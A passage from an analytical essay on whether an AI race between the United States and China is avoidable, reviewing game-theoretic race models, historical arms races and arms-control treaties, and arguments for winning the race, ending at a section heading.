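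Some formal arguments for an unavoidable race leave out the danger from AI itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that slows down for safety while its rival doesn't always ends up less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum, however dangerous AI is. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that governments feel the threat of a rival at once, while the threat from AI itself lies in the future. This may well describe how some governments think, but it doesn't show that they are right to think that way.

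### How much safety can a leader afford?

A country can also cut only some of its safety work to move faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

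Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. The laggard can overtake by choosing a level of safety just over 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard expects about s − 0.2 from overtaking and s × (1 − enmity) from letting the leader win. Overtaking pays only if s is greater than 0.2 divided by the enmity. The leader therefore goes up to that point and no further, which gives the rule:

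safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.7 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would give the laggard an expected payoff of just under 0.5, compared with 0.35 from losing, so it would prefer to win. If enmity were only 0.2, the leader could choose full safety and the laggard would still gain nothing by overtaking.

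This model measures a lead in the same units as safety, not in months, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. A country that is a year ahead might still have a small lead in this sense if its rival could make up the year by being reckless.

The rule supports both people who want a larger American lead and people who want less enmity. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But the steps that doubled America's lead could also double the enmity, which would leave safety at 0.4.

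More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, enmity is at its maximum and everyone's capability is public. They find an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and if capability matters enough, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

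In the model, information about capabilities can also increase the risk. With two teams and the same settings, the risk is zero if no team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When enmity is lower and the teams differ less, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as either, but governments can't choose it.

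### When the winner is uncertain

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. But real research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for this by adding a measure they call decisiveness. A team that performs better by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20.

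Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines when openness helps. If two countries learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply. In one simulated case with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above about 6. Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a country may wrongly believe it is far behind and take risks to catch up, as the researchers think the United States did with missiles in the late 1950s.

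A government that thinks the route to superintelligence is clear will expect every bit of extra speed to matter. If it thinks several more breakthroughs are needed, and that luck will decide who makes them, it has less reason to give up safety for a small advantage. People who exaggerate the speed and certainty of AI progress are therefore partly responsible for the risks that governments take.

How much safety a country chooses also depends on who its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and so take more risks. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. Americans who worry that China would be careless might see this as a reason to win, but in the model the same worry also makes America more careless.

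A larger lead does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a laggard would deploy a risky technology. If hostility is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, it waits until it has caught up. A capable and very hostile laggard may deploy the technology while still behind. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make America safer by widening its lead while relations with China get worse.

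### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams at maximum enmity consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows catastrophe to be much worse than defeat, even for the bitterest rivals. In its model, each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by one that paused carries none. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to each side, where C can be arbitrarily large. When C is 2, the gap between defeat and catastrophe is twice the gap between victory and defeat.

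They find four possible situations, depending mainly on C and on how far ahead the leader is:

- In "Preemption" both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
- In "Trust" each would pause if the other did and race if the other did. This is the stag hunt again.
- In "Safe Harmony" both pause, because catastrophe is so bad that a state prefers to pause even if its rival races.
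- In "Subversion" the leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard takes the chance to overtake.

Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be before a mutual pause can last. The table uses their settings and adds a lead of 0.2 in the last row. That lead would give the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states behaved alike.

| Situation | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which a mutual pause is the only stable outcome |
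|---|---|---|
| States level, winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but a smaller winner's advantage (0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but one state leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Anyone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as defeat would therefore want a pause in every row. Someone who thinks catastrophe is only slightly worse than living under the rival's power would race in most of them. Uncertainty about who would win makes a pause more attractive, in line with the findings on decisiveness. So does a smaller advantage for the winner, which means that doubts about whether the winner could dominate its rival weaken the case for racing.

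A lead makes a mutual pause harder to start, because the laggard has little to lose by cheating and prefers to cheat until C reaches 3.6. Above that level, trust no longer matters, because the leader would pause regardless and the laggard knows it. When the states are level, a pause is possible once C reaches 1.6, but it depends on trust until C reaches 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues make pausing look more attractive than it may be. In their model, a pause removes all danger and still lets one of the states win safely. A decades-long moratorium would delay the benefits too, and one that ended before researchers had solved the safety problems would leave some of the danger. Two of the seven researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. However, they argue only that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest,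 and they accept that competition dominates at present.

### Is AI competition already a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong (2026), who teach at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In a race, they say, only one side can enjoy the prize, and neither can easily keep the other away from it. AI models differ on both points. A company can shut people out of its model, as OpenAI did with users in China, but one person's use doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Anybody can run DeepSeek's open models.

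In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the stag represents the commercial gains from cooperation and the avoidance of mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. They add that selling chips to China gives Americans cheaper electronics and gives America leverage over countries that depend on its technology.

This is a good argument about the commercial race, but it doesn't carry over to military power, because one country's superiority is another's inferiority. Which game countries are in also depends on whether a country would do better by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, not on the kind of prize. A country might still be tempted to break an agreement about a prize both sides could enjoy. For superintelligence, the stronger case for a stag hunt rests on shared danger. Katzke and Futerman argue on that basis that the contest is a "trust dilemma"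 rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Countries as single actors

All these models treat a country, or a team, as a single player with clear goals. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies. In practice, American companies are racing one another, and a government that wanted to hold back would first have to restrain them. If several companies in each country are close together in the race, the five-team result from *Racing to the Precipice* may apply better than the two-team result.

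Decision-makers also have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues mention American presidents, who face an election every four years and may care more about a short-term victory than about the country's long-term safety. A company's founders could receive much of the reward for winning while everybody shares the risk. So a race could happen even if it is irrational for both countries, because it suits the people who run it.

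Competition inside a country is also easier to stop than competition between countries, because a government can impose safety rules on all its companies that none might dare to adopt alone. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for a similar reason. Merging would not end the race with a foreign rival, but it would leave each country's leading project with fewer close rivals.

### One finish line

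Most of the models also end when the first country builds advanced AI, so they leave out any later danger from the second country's project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that including this danger can greatly change the results. It models a leader and a follower six months behind, using illustrative figures that include an 80% chance of catastrophe if both race. If both instead pause for two years while continuing their safety research, the chance falls to 7%, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its project. If the follower also finishes its project, the pause lowers the chance only to 79%.

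A second dangerous project can also weaken each country's incentive to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied races in which the loser tests its technology too. Each country then benefits less from its own caution, because the other can still cause a disaster, so both become less careful.

If each additional racer adds enough danger, a country may prefer to stay out even when its rival is racing. In the example with a 30% danger from one racer, this would happen if a second racer raised the danger above about 77%. That is a large increase, which explains why mutual racing is so hard to rule out. Once a rival is racing, most of the risk already exists, and a country usually loses more by losing the race than it gains by not adding to the risk.

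Gan also finds that a leader can pause for longer than the length of its lead without being overtaken. By his figures, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so one that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. On these assumptions, the leader could pause alone for most of a year and still be ahead, so competition would not always force it to hurry. A longer pause would let the follower overtake it.

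### Shared beliefs about risk

The numbers in a payoff table stand for what governments believe. A stag hunt requires both governments to believe that racing is dangerous, so one unworried government is enough to start a race that the other doesn't want. Suppose American officials put the danger of racing alone at 30% and Chinese officials put it at 10%. The Americans would keep an agreement if the Chinese did, but the Chinese would rather race whatever the Americans do. If the Americans know this, they will race too, because racing then gives them 0.36 and holding back gives them 0.14.

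The same thing can happen when both governments are worried but neither knows that the other is. If each puts the danger at 30% but sees more than a 31% chance that the other will race, both will race. This is why Abraham and colleagues want "common knowledge" of the risks, meaning that each side is worried, knows that the other is worried, and knows that the other knows. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* says this may be hard to achieve because one country's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to another, and because soldiers, scientists and politicians within a single government can disagree about how uncertain the future is.

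Some evidence suggests that concern about AI risk is widespread. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also note that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and that several governments then set up safety institutes. The LessWrong essay reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Xi Jinping has mentioned "loss of control" in a speech.

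These statements are far from a stable agreement. Company heads don't sign treaties, and a leader can mention a danger without giving up anything to avoid it. Much of the evidence that Roussel and colleagues use to show rising concern dates from 2023 and 2024, before the United States adopted an action plan about winning the race. Convincing evidence would be a real sacrifice, such as a government slowing its own best project because it feared losing control. Neither government has made one on that scale.

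### A single round of play

Real governments choose repeatedly, and a country that cheats this year may suffer for it next year. Game theorists have known for decades that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both defect in the last round because neither can be punished afterward. Expecting that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

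AGI complicates this because its arrival could end the game at any time. Abraham and colleagues therefore modeled a series of rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives, and let the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country holds back until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat can keep both restrained if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and they earn more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when both accelerate. The threat does little to deter either country if AGI is likely to arrive soon, because the one that accelerates first may win before its rival can respond.

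An agreement to restrain AI development becomes harder to sustain as governments come to expect AGI sooner, unless their fear of catastrophe also grows. Restraint also may not earn countries more than racing would before AGI arrives. Faster development brings better products, and a government that saw an agreement costing its companies money would be tempted to leave.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, begins with a game in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the competition more intense, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear only when the model includes risks that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as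 misuse and loss of control.

A country's position during the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between a safe and an unsafe way to develop AI. The unsafe choice always earned more points in that round but added to the risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each if they escaped disaster, so if the final risk was above about 13%, both would do better on average by always being safe. Players who fell behind still tended towards the unsafe choice. A game played for points is only weak evidence about governments, but the result fits the theoretical worry that countries take more risks when they fall behind.

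Shared benefits, as well as threats, can sustain cooperation over time. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, because each loses something valuable if the pact breaks down.

Gan's paper, which examines what happens to a pause as time passes, assumes each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1. Without monitoring, both would race. But if there is a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to respond, a breakout is worth only 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. Monitoring doesn't need to be close to perfect to deter a rational government, though a government determined to cheat would still succeed about two times in three.

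A pause gets harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI, but one that cheats two years later needs less than six. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan admits that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, so the specific dates mean little. But any pause that lets countries keep building up computing power would face the same problem, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

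## What do earlier arms races show about whether this one can be avoided?

Governments have faced the choice between racing a rival and holding back before, and some of the records are now open. In two cases the United States raced against a rival that was barely competing. In others, rivals agreed to limits. Some of these agreements held for years, but in one case one side broke the agreement from the start. We can use these cases to test two premises of the argument for racing: that the rival will race whatever we do, and that no agreement to hold back could be reached or checked. There are too few cases to show how often restraint works, and historians write more about races that happened than about races nobody started.

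### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The historian Alex Wellerstein finds in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about German work, and he assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. He also wanted a bigger American programme, and the warning helped him argue for one.

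He was right that the German physicists understood a bomb was possible. But in 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept only a small reactor project, so from then on the United States was racing alone.

British intelligence had largely worked this out by the end of 1943. Its agents easily kept track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while there was a real possibility that it was wrong. He had a point, because failing to find a secret project doesn't prove there isn't one. But by that standard, almost nothing short of occupying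 Germany could have settled the question.

The Allies then occupied Germany. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies, seized documents, inspected laboratories, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have had some doubt until the following spring, when Alsos confiscated the German equipment and detained the scientists.

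Work on the bomb continued after the German threat had gone, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos at that point. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory was right, and others because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This claim rests on Rotblat's memory of a private conversation four decades earlier. But Wellerstein confirms that the project's purpose was shifting, since Roosevelt's science adviser was discussing using the bomb against Japan with the president as early as June 1943.

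It was reasonable in 1939 to fear a German atomic bomb and to try to build one first as a precaution. But the Manhattan Project continued after that danger had passed, and it also helped create the next rival. Spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, much sooner than American analysts expected. A crash programme to beat China to superintelligence could likewise continue after it became clear that China wasn't trying to build it, and could give China a great deal to copy.

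### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then boasted of mass-producing these missiles, and many Americans concluded that their country was falling dangerously behind.

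The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies and declassified documents, compares American intelligence agencies' forecasts in an estimate approved in February 1960 with the findings of later analysis.

| Middle of the year | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast of the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
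| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The forecasts mattered because that many missiles could have threatened America's bombers, which were then its main means of retaliation. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* from the same period, analysts judged that the largest programme they considered likely would let the Soviets badly damage most American bomber bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961.

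Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few copies of their first ICBM, because it was so cumbersome, and to wait for a better missile. They kept the decision secret, and Khrushchev's boasts contradicted it. Analysts took the repeated tests they saw as a sign that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely.

American politics and budgets made the error worse. In a later estimate, the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have about 200 missiles in mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which had less to gain from a large Soviet missile threat, predicted about 50. Senator Stuart Symington wrote to Eisenhower, passing on the CIA's projection that the Soviets would have 500 operational missiles within a few years and complaining that the agency was vastly understating Soviet tests.

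There were good reasons for doubt well before the matter was settled. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a programme of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence.

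Satellites ended the argument over the missile gap. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. By September 1961 the agencies had enough coverage to cut their estimate to 10–25 Soviet launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still put the number at about 50. The CIA's historians conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably by 1959.

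The correction came too late to prevent an American build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets didn't stay behind, either. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the same agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but the Soviets had more than 1,000 by the end of that year. Historians disagree about how far the American build-up drove the Soviet one, since the Soviets were already developing better missiles in 1961.

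American analysts badly overestimated the Soviet Union and then, a few years later, underestimated it. People who cite the missile gap as a reason to dismiss Chinese ambitions in AI tend to leave out the second mistake. By contrast, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) warns against believing every claim of a new race, including the one in AI, but also insists that China and Russia are real threats. Better information about China would be valuable whether it showed a larger or a smaller threat than expected.

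### The battleship treaty of 1922

According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, the idea of an arms race became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build warships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning another round of warship building. This time each country was right about its rivals' plans, and many of the ships had already been ordered or begun. But Britain was deep in debt, the US Congress was reluctant to pay, and Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy.

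In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them half-built. He named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Less than three months later, five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. It also stopped nearly all new construction of them for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

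The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the big navies promptly began building cruisers of that size. A second conference, in 1927, failed to stop this, and a third, in 1930, succeeded for a time. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If it capped the compute used to train a model, for example, developers would put more effort into better algorithms or into giving finished models more time to think.

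The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, and Japan and Italy built some cruisers heavier than they admitted. But a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign officials could watch, so nobody could build a secret fleet of them. The limits on battleships held until Japan, whose naval officers had come to resent being allowed a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and they lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty had stopped one race and delayed another by about 14 years.

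### The missile treaty of 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile aimed mainly at Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in response, and also offered talks. Both sides then had reason to fear an attack that would leave them only minutes to react. The talks broke down in 1983, when the first American missiles arrived, and resumed in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that year, wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and was willing to give up more missiles than the Americans gave up.

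Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its former bases at short notice, and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile factories.

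The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing both the alleged violation and the fact that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The ban had therefore worked well for about two decades, and the alleged cheating came only after inspections had ended.

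*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study written mainly under contract to OpenAI, looked at three types of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used inspection system for each, though weaker, earlier systems had failed significantly. But inspection can't keep a government in a treaty it no longer wants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned.

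### The germ weapons treaty that the Soviets broke

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The United States could give them up because its nuclear weapons already deterred any attacker and they were unreliable on a battlefield. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or stockpiling such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

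Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the Americans would keep a secret programme, and their own government built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992.

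The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for people who think China would cheat on an AI agreement. The Soviets signed a ban on these weapons and then used it as cover for making them. The equipment for making vaccines looks much like the equipment for making weapons, and it could be just as hard to tell what an AI company's data centre is being used for. The United States came to little harm from keeping to the ban, but only because it had other means of defending itself. A country that kept an agreement on superintelligence while its rival broke it might have no other defence.

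The Soviet programme was also a race against an imaginary competitor. Inspections of American laboratories might have removed one reason for it, although Soviet leaders could have wanted the weapons anyway.

### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, though no treaty sent inspectors into fertility clinics. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person may well be possible, but no case has been confirmed.

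Restraint over editing the genes of human embryos has been less complete. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later passed a law specifically making such work a crime. China did not fear a rival succeeding in this work, and it had nothing to gain by protecting him.

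These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. But they are weak evidence about AI, because neither technology was likely to bring a country much power or money. Cloning was also visibly unsafe, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A government that banned it gave up very little, even if other governments didn't follow.

### What made limits possible

The battleship and missile treaties worked best where cheating would have been easy to see. This matters because, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, no higher authority can enforce an arms treaty. States mostly rely on the threat of responding in kind, which requires them to know about a breach. A giant AI data centre is easy to find, but seeing it from above doesn't show what its chips are doing. The 2023 study of nuclear inspections gives reasons for cautious optimism about verification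 for AI that takes huge amounts of compute to develop, provided that governments prepare in advance.

Rough equality also seems to help rivals agree to limits. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up, so the main agreements came only in the 1970s. He thinks China should want talks sooner than the Soviets did, because it is behind and has reason to fear an American cyberattack. He suggests the two countries use their shared dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb.

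In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but it rejected the American plan for international control and hurried to build one. Being behind seems to give a country a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to catch up first. The battleship treaty suggests that a country is more likely to accept limits if it expects to fall further behind without them. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage because American shipyards could otherwise have greatly widened the gap. China might accept a similar bargain if it expected the American lead to grow, but it has less reason to if it thinks its laboratories are only months from the frontier.

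The two countries would also have trouble agreeing on what equality meant. Hughes could compare navies by the tonnage of their ships. CEPA asks how anyone would measure who is ahead in AI, and how better AI turns into national power, and finds that the arms races of the last century offer little help in answering these questions.

Cost gave governments another reason to stop building battleships. AI is far more expensive. Ferguson cites forecasts of up to $9 trillion in capital spending over five years. But much of that money is coming from private investors who expect a profit, whereas navies expected no financial return from battleships. The financial pressure that led Hughes to negotiate is therefore mostly missing, at least until investors lose confidence.

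Fear has often mattered as much as money in restraining arms races. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 took the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests above ground. An alarming accident with AI might have the same effect, but only if it frightened both governments and left them able to act.

### Why AI could be harder to limit

The most obvious difference from earlier arms races is that AI has many civilian uses. An article published by CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, objects to the phrase "AI arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. Scrapping battleships did the civilian economy almost no harm, but a broad limit on AI could mean losing new medicines and a great deal of growth.

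Governments have dealt with a milder version of this problem in chemicals, which are also useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, sends inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The treaty bans particular uses and amounts of chemicals but lets the industry operate. An AI agreement would be easier to accept if it similarly singled out the most dangerous systems, though singling them out would be harder if they were also the most profitable.

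Software is also easy to copy. A government that deletes a model can keep a copy on a few hard drives, which was not possible with the SS-20 missiles that Soviet engineers destroyed. Dangerous abilities also spread, and Ferguson reports Anthropic's own estimate that open-source developers and foreign programmes will match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that arms control is more difficult when many actors can get hold of a technology and one defection tempts others to follow. Limiting the building of new systems is therefore more promising than trying to take back old ones.

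Private companies develop most AI. Unlike the private shipyards that built battleships, which needed orders from governments, they have their own customers and their own influence over the law. Ferguson describes a political action committee, backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, that has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. An American president who wanted an agreement would have to overcome that opposition before asking anything of Beijing.

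The greatest difficulty may be how fast AI develops. American intelligence took four years after the first Soviet ICBM test to discover that there was no missile gap, and the Soviets still had only a few missiles by then. A government that misjudged a rival's AI for four years might not learn of its mistake until the race was over. Building chip factories and data centres is the slowest part of AI development and takes years, as building a battleship did. If an agreement tried to control only the models, inspectors might have just weeks to notice that something was wrong.

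## Why do some argue that the leading country should aim to win?

The speed of AI progress makes an agreement hard to police, and it is also the main reason some people want their country to win the race. They argue that once AI can improve itself, a lead of a few months could grow into lasting military superiority, and that a democracy should have that superiority before a dictatorship does. They also expect a lead to give the leading country time to make AI safe, and they warn that it would lose that lead if it held back alone.

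### From a lead of months to military superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument begins with AI research, because people do that job entirely on computers and AI could do it without robots or laboratories. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he calculates that once AI can replace human researchers, existing chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million of them, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. He expects research to go about ten times faster, so that a decade of progress would take a year. Research would speed up much less than the number of researchers would grow, because they would have to share a limited amount of compute for their experiments.

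Much of that progress would come from better algorithms, which let developers get the same results with less compute. Aschenbrenner estimates that the compute needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Over ten years that compounds to a factor of 100,000. His figures imply that a country with a lead could get this much more out of the same chips than its rival:

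| Lead | Advantage at today's research speed | Advantage when research goes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 300 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 100,000 times |

A lead that hardly matters today could therefore matter enormously during an intelligence explosion, even if the lead, measured in months, didn't grow. The capability gap would close again once the leader's progress slowed, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

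Aschenbrenner considers several reasons why research might not speed up this much. If AI could do only 70% of a researcher's job, the 30% left to people would limit the speed of research, which he thinks would delay the explosion by a couple of years. New ideas also get harder to find, but he replies that a millionfold increase in effort should more than make up for it. The objection he finds most compelling comes from James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to the leading labs' progress if more researchers would help so much. One plausible answer is that academics don't have enough compute, a shortage that would hold back automated researchers too.

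A shortage of new chips might not prevent an intelligence explosion, however. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable on the hardware developers already own, without waiting for new factories.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks the weapons AI makes possible would bring complete dominance, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He imagines AI that finds the quietest nuclear submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks a lead of only a few months might be enough, because AI with superhuman hacking abilities could shut down a rival's forces before anyone had built those factories.

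### Why the winner might not dominate

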